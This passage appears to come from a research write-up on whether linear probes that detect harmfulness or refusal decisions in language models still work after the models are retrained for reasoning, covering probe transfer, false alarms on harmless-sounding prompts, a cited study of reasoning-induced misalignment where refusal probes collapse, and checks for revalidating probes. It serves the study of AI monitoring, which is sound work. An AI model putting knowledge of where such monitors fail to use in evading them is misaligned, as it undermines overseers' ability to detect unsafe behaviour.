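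A rotation of this size has a limited effect on a probe. If rotation were the only change, a probe at an angle θ to the new direction would keep cos θ of the distance between the two classes, which is still 82% at 35°. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%.

But harmfulness is partly a matter of wording, which is the same for both models, so a probe that relies on alarming language could transfer well without detecting either model's assessment. On the separate set, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos also averaged over the last eight tokens of the plain text, without a chat template, so the result may not hold at the turn boundary, which chat training teaches the model to use.

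A probe for the model's decision to refuse or comply may be more fragile. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies models that become less safe after training on reasoning, and reports that such a probe collapses in certain layers, both at the last token and at the end of the prompt. This would fit the harmfulness results if retraining leaves the model's description of a request mostly intact but changes what the model does with it.

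Before reusing a probe on a retrained model, a researcher should collect new labels from that model, train a second probe on some of them and compare both probes on the rest. If only the new probe works, the old one no longer fits the model's activations. If neither works, the information may have moved to another token or layer, and the researcher has to search for a position again. The old probe's threshold also needs checking even if its AUROC is unchanged, because AUROC measures only how the scores are ranked. If every score rose by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same but false alarms would increase.
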